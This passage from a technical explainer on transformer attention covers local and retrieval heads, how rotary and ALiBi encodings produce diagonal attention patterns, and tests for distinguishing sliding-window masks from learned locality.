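If the preference is 10 on the original prompt, −10 on the altered one and 9 after the swap, the head's importance is 1/20, or 0.05. During the swap, the team held the outputs of later attention heads fixed so that they couldn't compensate. The team also traced heads that matter indirectly, by supplying information to other heads.

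Tan and colleagues called a head critical if its value was 0.01 or more and replaceable if it was below 0.005. By that standard, 29 heads were critical (6.5 percent), 407 were replaceable (91 percent) and 12 lay in between. The critical heads were scattered, and ten layers contained both critical and replaceable heads.

To check the ranking, the team disabled heads from the top of the list down. Disabling the top few, about 1 percent of the total, cut retrieval accuracy from near perfect to a small fraction, while disabling the same number of random heads left it near perfect. This is strong evidence that retrieval depends on the top heads, but much weaker evidence about the 407. Swapping one head at a time underestimates a head's importance when the model has a backup for it.

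A second experiment suggests that the list of 29 critical heads is too short. Tan and colleagues kept full attention in some heads, replaced the others with a recurrent mechanism and retrained the model. With 25 percent of heads kept, the model found a single hidden item in texts of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens in 98.7 percent of trials when the heads were chosen by importance and 59.4 percent when they were chosen at random. Keeping only 10 percent, which is still more than 29 heads, lowered accuracy on a harder test with several competing items from 38.4 to 18.7 percent. Either the ranking misses heads that matter, or the retrained model couldn't make full use of the ones it kept.

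Here too, a replaceable head isn't necessarily local. The recurrent mechanism carries a summary of the entire past, so it could replace a head that depends on the gist of a long text. Replacing the same 407 heads with windowed ones would test locality directly.

### Why the counts differ

| Model | Criterion for a local head | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | More than half of attention on the previous or next token | 6% |
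| BERT and translation encoders | Locality bias score above 3 | Over 25% in four of six tasks |
| Llama-3-8B | Works with sinks and recent tokens, counted in groups of four | 50% |
| Llama-2-7B | Works with sinks and recent tokens | 75% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | Not among the top 210 retrieval scores | 86% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Importance for retrieval below 0.005 | 91% |

The percentages rise because the criteria differ, not because models have become more local. The criteria for BERT and the translation encoders require a head to concentrate on neighbouring tokens. The other criteria require only that the model still works well without the head's access to distant tokens or its contribution to retrieval, so they also include sink heads and heads that do very little.

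The studies agree more on which layers the heads are in. Clark and colleagues found the heads that attend to adjacent tokens mainly in earlier layers, and Pande and colleagues found fewer local heads in later ones. In the Qwen3 models, the retrieval heads are concentrated in the deeper layers. Zhou and colleagues suggest that early layers are still building a representation of each token's meaning in its immediate context, and that a head can search for related content only once those representations are stable.

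The cut-offs are partly a matter of choice. Zhou and colleagues also tried keeping 30 percent of heads as retrieval heads, which would lower the local share to 70 percent, and accuracy hardly changed. When they kept only 10 percent, the score on a set of mathematics questions dropped from 88.2 to 79.3. The tests therefore give a rough upper limit on how many heads in that model can work without distant tokens, but many lower counts fit the results equally well.

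Text length matters even more, because "nearby" has no fixed meaning. Pande and colleagues set the limit at two tokens, and Zhou and colleagues set it at 8,192. A BERT passage of 128 tokens fits well within the larger limit, so by that standard every head in BERT is local, including those that spread their attention over the whole passage. A head in the Qwen3 programming model that regularly attends 5,000 tokens back also counts as local, although its map on a text of that length would show no diagonal band.

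## How does a head learn a diagonal pattern without a window?

A head learns a diagonal pattern by making its logits depend more on the distance between query and key than on content. Most current language models use rotary positional encoding (RoPE), which makes this easy because a head's logits depend almost entirely on distance if its queries and keys are nearly the same for every token. Training determines which heads work this way and the distance at which their logits are highest.

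### How rotary encoding makes a logit depend on the lag

RoPE treats each pair of numbers in a query or key as an arrow in a plane and turns it by an angle equal to the token's position times a fixed frequency. Suppose a query arrow and a key arrow both have length 1 and start by pointing the same way, and the frequency is 0.5 radians per token. At position 5 the query arrow turns by 2.5 radians, and at position 3 the key arrow turns by 1.5. The angle between them is 1 radian, so their dot product is cos 1, or about 0.54. Moving both tokens 100 positions further adds 50 radians to each angle, so the dot product doesn't change.

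Each pair has its own frequency. With *d* numbers in a query and a base *b*, often 10,000, pair *r* turns by

$$\theta_r = b^{-2(r-1)/d}$$

radians per token. The fastest pair completes a turn every 6.3 tokens. Apart from the usual scaling, the logit is the sum over all pairs:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{r} \lVert q_i^{(r)} \rVert \, \lVert k_j^{(r)} \rVert \cos\!\big(\theta_r (i-j) + \varphi_{ij}^{(r)}\big)$$

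The lengths of the arrows and the starting angle φ between them come from the two tokens' vectors, and the term $\theta_r(i-j)$ comes from the lag. *TriAttention* (2026) derives the same series and stresses that the lengths and starting angles vary from token to token. So a RoPE logit generally depends on both the tokens' content and the distance between them.

### Positional heads in Gemma 7B

The developers of RoPE argued that it makes attention decay with distance, which would produce a band automatically. In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) showed that this argument relies on the unusual assumption that every query and key is the same vector of ones. The logits do tend to fall with distance in that case, but with random queries and keys, the expected logit is zero at every lag. They also proved that for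 any query and any lag, there is a key that puts the highest logit exactly at that lag. This key can be constructed by rotating the query forward by that number of steps. RoPE can therefore produce a line at lag 1,000 as well as at lag 1.

Barbero and colleagues then examined how Google's Gemma 7B uses the 128 pairs in each head. In most layers, the slow pairs had the longest arrows and so the most potential influence on the logits. In the first layer, two of the 16 heads stood out for using the fastest pairs. One attended to the current token and the other to the previous token, apparently regardless of what the tokens were. Fast pairs are suited to picking out a single position because one step turns the fastest arrow by a full radian, while the slowest needs about 10,000 steps to turn that far. It's unclear why the model has a head that attends only to the current token, since the residual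 connection already carries that token's state forward. Barbero and colleagues suggest it may be a flaw in training.

A head without positional encoding can't reliably produce either pattern. If a text repeats one token, all the keys are identical, so the logits in each row are equal and the head must spread its weight evenly. Barbero and colleagues proved that a head with RoPE can make both patterns as sharp as desired on texts up to any fixed length.

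Some heads combine position and content. One Gemma head attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start-of-text marker. On a passage full of contractions, its map would show fragments of a line one step below the diagonal. The fast pairs appear to restrict the match to the previous token, while a band of slow pairs probably directs attention to the start marker when there is no apostrophe.

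The very fastest pairs aren't essential for good predictions. Barbero and colleagues trained versions of a two-billion-parameter Gemma model from scratch and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text:

| Positional encoding | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 4.86 |
| RoPE on all pairs | 4.46 |
| RoPE without the fastest quarter | 4.46 |
| RoPE without the slowest quarter | 4.44 |

Without the fastest quarter of the pairs, the fastest remaining pair turns about 0.1 radians per token. A head could still build a sharp line from such pairs if its queries and keys were long enough. The experiment doesn't show whether the model did that or managed with fewer positional heads.

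### Measuring slash heads

In January 2026, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, gave a general account of slash heads. They measured the average weight along one line parallel to the diagonal. For a text of *N* tokens and a lag Δ, the average slash score is

$$\text{slash score}(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N-\Delta} \sum_{i=\Delta+1}^{N} A_{i,\,i-\Delta}\right],$$

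where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over prompts. If tokens 2, 3 and 4 of a four-token text give 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 of their attention to the token before them, the score at lag 1 is 0.3.

Cheng and colleagues called a head slash-dominant if its score at some lag was at least 0.1. They used 500 prompts from LongBench v2, a collection of questions about long documents, and cut each prompt to 6,000 tokens. They left out the first four tokens because attention sinks there could have distorted the averages. All three models they tested, Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had slash-dominant heads at lags between 0 and 4.

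At token 6,000, evenly spread attention would give each key a weight of 0.00017, so a weight of 0.1 is 600 times that. But a head can meet a cut-off of 0.1 while giving 90 percent of its attention to other tokens. For BERT, Clark and colleagues used a much stricter cut-off of more than half of a head's attention.

To test whether the pattern depended on the text, Cheng and colleagues replaced the prompts with 500 sequences of 6,000 random tokens, drawn with equal probability from the vocabulary. The lines remained, with scores generally as high as on the real documents or higher, and most heads kept more than half of their original score. Random tokens have no grammar or meaning, so these can't explain the lines.

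The test by Cheng and colleagues supports the claim that slash patterns are a property of the trained model and not of the text. They conclude that the patterns are intrinsic to the model architecture, but the test used trained parameters throughout, so it doesn't show that the architecture would produce the same patterns without training.

### Why nearly identical queries and keys draw a line

Cheng and colleagues examined the queries and keys before rotation. On average, in the slash heads of each model, a single direction accounted for more than 90 percent of the total squared length of the queries, the keys or both. The share was lower in other heads. The lengths also varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 12 percent of the mean.

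The token states vary much more than the queries and keys, so the head must filter out most of the differences between them. In the first layers of Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B, the token vectors share a component, and the slash heads' query and key matrices mainly pick up that component. Cheng and colleagues attribute the similarity in Qwen2.5-7B to a large constant that the model adds to every query or key.

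When the queries and keys barely vary, neither do the arrow lengths and starting angles in the RoPE formula. They reduce to a constant amplitude $c_r$ and a constant angle $\varphi_r$ for each pair:

$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_r c_r \cos\!\big(\theta_r (i-j) + \varphi_r\big)$$

All cells at the same lag now have nearly the same logit, and a lag where many cosines peak together becomes a bright line.

Here is an invented head with three pairs, which turn by 1, 0.3 and 0.001 radians per token. Each has an amplitude of 4, and the starting angles put all three peaks at lag 1. The last column gives the attention weights of a token with ten permitted keys, at lags 0 to 9:

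| Lag | Fast pair | Medium pair | Slow pair | Logit | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.16 | 3.82 | 4.00 | 9.98 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 12.00 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 2.16 | 3.82 | 4.00 | 9.98 | 0.10 |
| 3 | −1.66 | 3.30 | 4.00 | 5.64 | 0.001 |
| 4 | −3.96 | 2.49 | 4.00 | 2.53 | <0.001 |
| 7 | 3.84 | −0.91 | 4.00 | 6.93 | 0.005 |

The fast pair makes the peak narrow, but it rotates almost a full turn between lags 1 and 7. On its own, it would give those lags weights of 0.38 and 0.33, so the map would have two lines of similar brightness. The medium pair suppresses the second line because its contribution is close to its peak at lag 1 and negative at lag 7. The slow pair adds 4.00 at every lag shown, a constant that cancels in the softmax.

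Cheng and colleagues found results consistent with this in an experiment on the real models. They divided the pairs into fast, medium and slow groups and stopped the rotation of six pairs, about a tenth of the total, in one group at a time. Stopping fast pairs lowered the slash scores in all three models. Stopping medium pairs had a mild effect, and stopping slow pairs had the least.

The formula works best when both the queries and the keys are nearly constant. Cheng and colleagues found a share above 90 percent for at least one of the two, which is a weaker condition. If the keys still vary, some tokens receive more weight than others at the same lag, so the line has brighter and dimmer stretches.

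To move a peak from lag 0 to lag 1, a head has to turn its queries relative to its keys. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) found that the more a head's query-key interaction involved such a turn, the more the head tended to attend to the previous token. The correlations were between 0.42 and 0.53 in a Llama model and two other models, with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. In the positional heads, the turn was concentrated in the fast pairs.

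### Repeated lines at longer lags

Cosines repeat, so one preferred lag can produce several diagonal lines. In the invented head, the fast pair completes ten turns in 62.8 tokens and the medium pair completes three, so at lag 64 both are almost exactly where they were at lag 1. The logit at lag 64 is 11.93, and the weight is 93 percent of the weight at lag 1. On a 200-token text, the map would show a second line at lag 64 that serves no purpose.

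In *WavePrune*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) call such lines "ghost" sub-diagonals and prove that if all queries are identical and all keys are identical, infinitely many lags have logits arbitrarily close to the highest. Real heads have more pairs than the invented head, so close matches are rarer, but a longer text can contain more of them.

In Qwen3-8B, Du and colleagues found a head in the first layer with a strong line at lag 1 and many fainter lines farther back. When they changed the model so that each pair stopped contributing to the logit after one full turn, the fainter lines disappeared and the line at lag 1 remained. In the invented head, this change would remove the contributions of the fast and medium pairs at lag 64, lowering the logit there from 11.93 to 3.99.

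Applying the method to every head of Qwen3-8B without further training raised the model's average score on HELMET, a set of long-text tasks, from 35.7 to 40.0. Three other models also improved, but Llama3.1-8B's score fell from 38.2 to 35.2. The contributions beyond the first turn, which produce the ghost lines, therefore seem unnecessary in most of the tested models, though perhaps not in all.

These results raise doubts about the slash heads that Cheng and colleagues found at long lags. They searched lags from 500 to 5,000 with a threshold of 0.001 and found lines in Qwen2.5 at lags such as 804, 937 and 1,934. At lag 1,934, the uniform baseline averages about 0.0003 on a 6,000-token text, so a head can pass the threshold with less than four times the baseline. The lines persisted on random tokens, so the text did not cause them, but the periodicity of RoPE could have. One of the heads had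 several lines at lags of 900 or more, as expected from Du and colleagues' explanation.

### Slowly changing queries and keys

Another paper from January 2026 starts from how a head's queries and keys change along the text. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Attention Patterns Exist*, proved that if both change little from one token to the next, logits stay nearly constant along each diagonal. Compare the logit for tokens *i* and *j* with the logit one step down and to the right. The lag is the same, so RoPE applies the same rotation *R*, and the difference is

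$$s_{i+1,\,j+1} - s_{ij} = (q_{i+1} - q_i)^{\top} R\, k_{j+1} + q_i^{\top} R\,(k_{j+1} - k_j).$$

A rotation doesn't change the length of a vector. If consecutive queries and consecutive keys differ by at most ε, and their lengths never exceed $B_q$ and $B_k$, then

$$|s_{i+1,\,j+1} - s_{ij}| \le (B_q + B_k)\,\varepsilon.$$

With lengths up to 10 and ε = 0.01, the logit changes by at most 0.2 in one step. Over 100 steps the bound grows to 20, so a line can fade or vanish further down the map.

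The theorem doesn't determine which diagonal is bright, or whether any is. A head whose logits are all zero meets the conditions exactly, but its attention map is uniform. Explaining a peak at a particular lag still requires the sum of cosines or a match in content.

In both accounts, RoPE gives all cells at the same lag the same rotation, so a line appears when the content changes little along the diagonal. Cheng and colleagues set a stricter condition, requiring similarity across the whole text and not just between neighbours. Random tokens help tell the two cases apart. If a head's queries change slowly only because the text's topic does, random tokens should break up its line. The slash heads that Cheng and colleagues tested kept their lines, so their queries and keys must stay similar even when neighbouring tokens are unrelated.

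The accounts differ more on which frequencies matter. Barbero and colleagues emphasize the fastest pairs, and Cheng and colleagues add the medium ones. Yang and colleagues argue that a diagonal doesn't require high frequencies alone. They describe a Qwen2.5 head that has a single diagonal and whose largest key component takes more than two million tokens to complete a turn. But like the slow pair in the invented head, a component this slow adds almost the same amount at every lag in a text of ordinary length, so it can dominate the size of the logits without determining where they peak.

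When Yang and colleagues moved this large component to faster-rotating pairs, parallel lines appeared. By their formula, the lines are $2\pi/\theta_r$ tokens apart, the number of tokens in one full turn. Lowering the RoPE base brought the lines closer together, consistent with the formula. The lines also faded at longer distances, which they attribute to queries and keys becoming less similar.

They also separated the effects of RoPE and similarity in a head with a clean diagonal. The average cosine similarity of its consecutive queries was 0.99, where 1 means the vectors point the same way.

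| Change to the head | Resulting map |
|---|---|
| None | smooth diagonal |
| RoPE switched off | rough, broken diagonal with vertical streaks |
| Some queries moved to other positions, similarity 0.97 | diagonal with scattered bright cells |

Without RoPE, the logits no longer contained the lag, but a rough diagonal remained. The head must therefore have matched queries with nearby keys through similarities in the token states, though this is evidence from only one head.

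Such similarities can arise without positional encoding or training. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) scored how consistently nearby tokens have similar vectors. The input vectors scored 0.39 in an untrained model and 0.54 in a trained one. After one causal attention layer, the score was at least 0.84. This is probably because neighbouring tokens combine almost the same values. If a head spreads its attention evenly, token 101 averages the same hundred values as token 100, plus its own. A head in the next layer that attends to tokens with similar vectors will then tend to favour nearby ones.

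### ALiBi as a soft window

ALiBi's penalty on distant keys is a fixed slope *m* times the lag. In a model with eight heads, the slopes run from 1/2 to 1/256, halving from one head to the next. If a head's content logits are all equal, its weights fall by the factor $e^{-m}$ with each step back. On a long text this gives:

| Slope | Mean lag | Latest keys that hold 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|
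| 1/2 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 1/16 | 15.5 | 74 |
| 1/256 | 255.5 | 1,179 |

An untrained head therefore has a diagonal band, as it would with a window. But this band fades gradually, and a strong match can overcome the distance penalty. With a slope of 1/16, the penalty lowers the logit of a key 160 tokens back by 10, so that key can still receive more attention than nearby keys if its content logit is more than 10 higher than theirs.

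Chi and colleagues compared ALiBi with actual windows in models trained on texts of 512 tokens. For this experiment, they gave every head in a model the same slope. The figures are perplexities:

| Restriction | 512 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ALiBi, slope 1 | 9.45 | 9.21 |
| ALiBi, slope 1/4 | 6.65 | 7.08 |
| ALiBi, slope 1/16 | 5.85 | 8.66 |
| ALiBi, slope 1/256 | 5.70 | 96.0 |
| Window of 40 | 8.27 | 8.27 |
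| Window of 100 | 7.04 | 7.02 |
| Window of 160 | 6.41 | 67.5 |
| Window of 320 | 6.04 | 202 |

Steep slopes, like narrow windows, gave mediocre but stable predictions. Gentle slopes, like wide windows, did better on short texts but failed on long ones. The usual mixture of slopes did better than any of these settings, with a perplexity of 5.57 on short texts and 5.95 on long ones.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, analysed what happens when ALiBi layers are stacked. In each layer, the attention weights fall exponentially with the lag. Across layers, the lag with the most total influence on a token is about

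$$\frac{t}{e^m - 1}$$

after *t* layers. With a slope of 1/2 and 12 layers, this is about 18 tokens, although every single map is brightest at the current token. The fraction $1/(e^m-1)$ is the mean lag from the table above, so each layer moves the centre of influence back by one average step.

### Position bias from the masks alone

The causal mask also creates a positional preference, but toward the start of the text. Wu and colleagues proved that in a network of causal attention layers with no positional encoding, the first token's share of the influence approaches 100 percent as layers are added. For example, suppose each token in a three-token text attends equally to itself and every earlier token. After one layer, token 3 draws a third of its state from each token. After two layers, it draws 61 percent from token 1, 28 percent from token 2 and 11 percent from itself, because the first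 layer had already mixed token 1 into tokens 2 and 3.

A sliding window slows this process but doesn't stop it. With *W* = 2 and the same three tokens, token 3 draws nothing from token 1 after one layer, 25 percent after two and 50 percent after three. Every map has the same band, so a strong bias towards the first token can build up even in a model whose maps are all diagonal.

The proof leaves out residual connections, and *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) notes that large trained models don't show the collapse onto the first token that the theorem predicts. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) adds residual connections to the calculation, so part of the last token's vector passes through every layer unchanged. If each layer keeps 95 percent of a state, 19 percent of the original input remains after 32 layers. Before any training, influence then follows a U-shaped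 curve, with most of it coming from the first tokens and the last one. The last token's influence doesn't show up in an attention map because it bypasses attention.

Neither mask favours one particular lag within a map, so the masks don't explain the sharp lines in full-attention layers.

### What the encoding provides and what training selects

Wu and colleagues tested whether small two-layer networks could learn to favour certain positions. Each text had eight labelled items, followed by another item whose label the network had to give. During training, the matching item was always either the first or the last of the eight. Networks with RoPE or sine-wave encoding learned to favour both positions. Those with only a causal mask learned to favour the first but not the last, so whatever similarity neighbouring states had was not enough for these networks to learn to favour recent items.

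Cheng and colleagues analyzed mathematically how a simplified two-layer transformer learns which lag to attend to. The model receives pairs of inputs and answers, then a new input, and must give the matching answer. The first layer has to copy each input to the position of the answer that follows it, and the second has to find the answer whose input matches. This mechanism is called an induction head. The proof assumes that all token vectors share a common component and that the RoPE frequencies can add up to a sharp peak. Under these conditions, gradient descent produces a previous-token head in the first layer, which attends one step back because each input comes directly before its answer. Cheng and colleagues argue that if the input came five tokens before its answer, the same reasoning would give a line at lag 5.

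The frequencies also limit what a head can learn easily. In a simplified retrieval task, *AdaRoPE* (2026) found that the useful frequencies depended on how far back the head had to look. With standard RoPE, a head relied mainly on one pair of dimensions and left most others almost unused. When training also adjusted the frequencies, the head used more pairs and retrieved more accurately.

A diagonal pattern can therefore be both learned and architectural. All 16 heads in the first layer of Gemma 7B have the same RoPE frequencies, yet only two stood out as positional. The encoding made their diagonals easy to form, and training determined which heads formed them.

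## How can a mask-imposed band be told from a learned one?

A window mask gives a band a hard edge at lag *W*. Learned locality makes the weights uneven inside that edge, or creates a band where no mask requires one. Many windowed heads show both effects, so the task is usually to find out how much of the band the mask accounts for. The tests below run roughly from cheap to expensive:

| Test | What it can settle | Basis |
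|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the configuration and check the running mask | Whether the layer has a window | Documentation and bug reports |
| 2. Use a text no longer than *W* | Whether a band forms when the mask removes nothing | Definition of the mask |
| 3. Find the lag where exact zeros begin | Where the mask's edge lies | Definition of the mask |
| 4. Compare with the uniform baseline | How uneven the weights are inside the window | Definition of the baseline |
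| 5. Give a full-attention head the same window | Whether it ranks nearby keys as a windowed head does | Algebra of the softmax |
| 6. Look past the window, or widen it | How the head treats keys that the mask removed | Published for retrieval, not for maps |
| 7. Use random tokens | Whether the locality depends on position or content | Published for full-attention heads |
| 8. Remove the head or the distant keys | Whether the model's output depends on them | Published experiments |

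Tests 2 to 5 are derived from formulas. The arithmetic is certain, but using it to tell mask-imposed bands from learned ones is based on reasoning, not on published trials with trained models.

### Reading the configuration and checking the mask

In Transformers, a library for running open models, the configuration has one field for the window and another for the type of each layer. For Gemma 2, Hugging Face, which maintains the library, lists `sliding_window = 4096` and `layer_types = None`. The `None` is only the default for an optional list, and Gemma 2 still alternates windowed and full-attention layers. TransformerLens, a library for inspecting the inside of language models, has similar fields named `use_local_attn`, `window_size` and `attn_types`, according to *transformer_lens.HookedTransformerConfig*.

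The window size printed from a loaded model may differ from the published one. The note to the llama.cpp update *convert : force setting sliding_window from original config* explains that the Gemma 3 configuration class adjusts the window size when a program creates an instance of it. The converter in llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers, therefore takes the size from the original file when it converts EmbeddingGemma, a related model.

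Comments in code can also be out of date. In TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* (2026), a description near the top names GPT-Neo as the only model with local attention, but the same file later has a setting for the separate rotary base in Gemma 3's local layers.

Even a correct configuration doesn't guarantee that the software applies the mask. kernelpool (2026), in *Fix sliding window mask during generation*, traced a fault in Step-3.5-Flash to windowed layers that attended to all tokens during generation. The symptom was an essay on the history of AI that kept repeating "neural networks". An attention map from that run would have shown full attention in layers that the configuration lists as windowed. Cyrilvallez (2025), in *Fix mask slicing for models with HybridCache*, corrected an error in Transformers that affected every text longer than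 the window, so a check on a shorter text would have missed it.

Speed and memory use are poor evidence about the mask. SadRick, in *Mistral sliding_window implementation and flash_attn_func*, changed Mistral 7B's window size and found no effect on memory use or training time, although the code received the right value. Raschka points out that a program can also compute all the logits and then mask most of them, which gives the right result but takes nearly as much computation as full attention.

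Raschka recommends checking the layer directly against a plain, unoptimized computation on a short text. With a window of 4 and a text of ten tokens, the last row of the attention map should have nonzero weights for tokens 7 to 10 and zeros elsewhere. Repeating the check while the model generates one token at a time is also useful, because the fault in Step-3.5-Flash appeared during generation. In a related check, *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* reports that a small model with random parameters gave the same logits whether it processed a prompt in chunks or in one pass, both with the window and without it.

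If the software doesn't return attention weights, one can test the mask by changing the input vector of a single token at lag *W*, in that layer only, and checking whether the layer's output for the later token changes. If the mask is correct, the output stays exactly the same. Changing the token at lag *W* − 1 instead should usually alter the output, unless the head gives that token a negligible weight.

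Cache length is another clue. According to Hugging Face's *Cache strategies*, a windowed layer's cache stops growing at the window size. In the tests on Mistral 7B, it stopped at 4,095 positions, one fewer than the window, because the library kept only *W* − 1 earlier tokens and the current token supplies the last key. A longer cache doesn't prove that the window is missing, since a program may keep every key and still apply the mask.

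### Using a text no longer than the window

A sliding window at least as long as the text has no effect, as Huawei Ascend's *Sliding Window Attention (SWA)* confirms for software on Huawei's AI chips. Any band in the attention map for such a text therefore comes from training or from the text itself. For gpt-oss, which has a 128-token window, the text can be at most about a paragraph long.

A separate run isn't always necessary, because the window has no effect on the first *W* rows of a longer map either. With *W* = 128, these rows contain 8,256 permitted query-key pairs, which is often sufficient to show whether a head favours nearby tokens.

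The token count has to include everything the model receives. A chat program may add instructions before the user's question, so the input can exceed a 128-token window even if the question is only fifty words long.

The absence of a band on a short text is weak evidence that a head has no preference for nearby tokens. On a text of 100 tokens, a head that spreads its weight evenly over the latest 100 tokens produces a uniform triangle, exactly as a head with no such preference would. Their maps differ only on texts longer than 100 tokens.

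A band on a text shorter than the window is better evidence of something beyond the mask's direct effect, but it doesn't show that the head would have become local without a window. In a layer trained on long texts with a window of 128, training could only reward attention to the latest 128 tokens, so the band could still reflect the mask's effect on what the head learned.

### Finding where the zeros begin

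A mask-imposed band has a hard edge, which can be found by taking the highest weight at each lag across all rows of the map. In a layer with a sliding window of *W* tokens, this maximum is exactly zero at lag *W* and beyond. A learned band has no such edge because the softmax gives every permitted key a positive weight, however small. A single positive weight at lag *W* or more rules out a window of that size.

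Rounding can produce a false edge. Suppose a full-attention head gives a quarter of its weight to the current token, and its weights fall by a quarter with each step back:

$$A_{i,\,i-d} = 0.25 \times 0.75^{d}$$

The head's mean lag on a long text is 3. Many programs store attention weights in float16, a 16-bit format whose smallest positive number is about 0.00000006. In this format, the head's weights round to exactly zero from lag 56 onwards, so its map has a sharp edge even without a mask. In 32-bit numbers, the zeros begin only at about lag 300 or later. A mask's edge stays at the same lag at any precision, so a second run with 32-bit numbers shows whether a mask or rounding created the edge.

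The edge of a sliding window also stays at the same lag in every row past the *W*-th, whatever the text. If an apparent edge moves when the text changes, rounding or content-based key selection is a more likely cause. If the edge consists of vertical steps, the layer probably has a chunk mask.

If a model is available only through a web service, the nearest substitute is to hide a fact at different distances from the end of a text and ask for it. This test located the edge of Mistral 7B's window to within a few tokens, but retrieval can also fail for other reasons. In the same experiments, the original LLaMA 7B, which has full attention but is configured for only 2,048 tokens, found a hidden number in all 30 trials on texts of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens and in none of 15 trials on texts of 4,000. Mistral's success depended on the distance to the number, while LLaMA failed on the 4,000-token texts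 even when the number was only about 400 tokens from the end.

The substitute works only if every layer has a window. In a window hybrid, the full-attention layers can retrieve the fact from any distance, so success gives no information about the windowed layers.

### Comparing a head with the uniform baseline

In a windowed layer, token *i* can attend to at most *W* keys, so at the uniform baseline

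$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{\min(i, W)}, \qquad \text{mean lag} = \frac{\min(i, W) - 1}{2}.$$

With *W* = 128, every token from the 128th onwards has a baseline weight of 0.0078 per key and a baseline mean lag of 63.5.

Suppose two heads in such a layer both have a clear band on a text of several thousand tokens. One has a mean lag of 60, or 94 percent of the baseline, so the mask accounts for nearly all of its band. The other has a mean lag of 3, about 5 percent of the baseline, so it strongly favours the nearest tokens within the window. If its weights fall by a quarter with each step, as in the rounding example, it places 99 percent of its weight on the latest 16 tokens, and the mask's edge at lag 128 hardly affects its map.

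Tokens in the early rows have fewer keys and therefore a lower baseline. Averaged over all rows, the baseline is 59.4 instead of 63.5 for a 1,000-token text, and 43.2 for a 200-token text. A head with an average distance of 60 over the whole 1,000-token text would therefore be slightly less local than the baseline. The simplest remedy is to leave out the rows before the 128th.

A head can have a mean lag near the baseline without spreading its weight evenly. For example, a head that gives half its weight to the current token and half to the one at lag 120 has a mean lag of 60. Its entropy is only 0.69, compared with 4.85 for an even spread over 128 keys. A plot of the average weight at each lag would show two spikes instead of a flat line.

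In gpt-oss, one first has to rescale the visible weights to sum to one, because of the learned sink term.

A low mean lag can result from matching content as well as from a preference for nearby positions, and the baseline doesn't separate the two.

### Giving both heads the same window

Before comparing the mean lag of a full-attention head with that of a windowed head, a researcher has to renormalise the full-attention head's weights over the latest *W* keys, as a real window would.

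Here are three invented full-attention heads at token 10,000, before and after they receive a window of 128. The middle column gives the share of the original weight that lay inside the window:

| Head | Mean lag, full attention | Share inside the window | Mean lag, *W* = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local, with a sink | 4,501 | 0.50 | 3 |
| Retrieval | 5,880 | 0.02 | 3 |
| Uniform | 4,999.5 | 0.013 | 63.5 |

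The top head gives half its weight to the latest 128 tokens, with a mean lag of 3 among them. It gives 0.40 to the first token and spreads the remaining 0.10 over the tokens in between, at a mean lag of 5,000. Its overall mean lag is

$$0.50 \times 3 + 0.10 \times 5{,}000 + 0.40 \times 9{,}999 = 4{,}501,$$

or 90 percent of the full-attention baseline. By that measure it is barely local. The sink contributes most of the total. With a window of 128, its mean lag is 3, the same as that of the strongly local windowed head in the previous example.

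The retrieval head also has a matched mean lag of 3, which is misleading because the head gives 98 percent of its weight to a passage 6,000 tokens back and only 2 percent to keys inside the window. The matched mean lag measures how a head ranks the keys inside the window, and the share inside the window measures how much the head uses them, so the two numbers should be reported together. A head in a windowed layer has no corresponding share, because the mask always puts all of its key weight inside the window.

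Each row has to be renormalised separately before averaging, because the softmax in a windowed layer normalises each row separately. Suppose one row has 0.9 of its weight inside the window, at a mean lag of 2, and another has 0.1 inside, at a mean lag of 40. Renormalising each row and then averaging gives a mean lag of 21, which is comparable with a windowed layer's. Adding up the weights first and renormalising the total gives 5.8, which is not comparable because the first row counts nine times as much as the second.

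Some differences remain after the masks are matched. In Gemma 3, the two types of layer have different rotary bases, and the windowed heads were trained with the window in place. Comparing only heads of the same type avoids some of these complications. Bandarkar and colleagues compared the full-attention layers of hybrid models with those of ordinary models, and Yang and Song measured the sink in gpt-oss at full-attention layers.

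### Looking past the window

The logits beyond lag *W* show how a windowed head would weigh the keys that the mask removes. Standard tools don't always expose them. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.components.attention* defines attention scores as the query-key product immediately before the softmax, but the library adds the mask before it records these scores, so every cell outside the window contains minus infinity. For models with rotary encoding, a researcher can rebuild the missing logits by taking the product of the rotated queries and keys, which the library records as `hook_rot_q` and `hook_rot_k`, and dividing it by the usual scaling factor.

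Some models change the logits further. Gemma 2's configuration sets `attn_logit_softcapping` to 50, which limits the logits to between −50 and 50 through the formula

$$s' = 50 \tanh(s/50).$$

Capping reduces a logit of 50 to 38.1. It keeps the keys in the same order, but weights computed from the uncapped logits would be too concentrated on the highest-scoring keys.

Alternatively, one can widen the window and run the model again. If the band keeps its shape, the mask did not produce it. In a layer with *W* = 128, doubling the window would move the mean lag of a head with equal logits from 63.5 to 127.5, while a head whose weights keep falling by a quarter with each step back would stay at a mean lag of 3.

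The result is harder to interpret if attention spreads to the newly available keys. The mask may have blocked an existing preference for them, or the logits there may be arbitrary because the head was never trained on those keys.

The best published support comes from the retrieval experiments on Mistral 7B, which didn't examine attention maps. With its window switched off, the model failed every time on texts of 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, even when the number it had to retrieve was only about 1,650 tokens from the end, well inside the original window. With the window on, it retrieved all six numbers inside the window at those lengths. Removing a mask can therefore also disrupt how the model handles nearby tokens. Before reading a map from a widened window, one should check that the model still produces sensible text.

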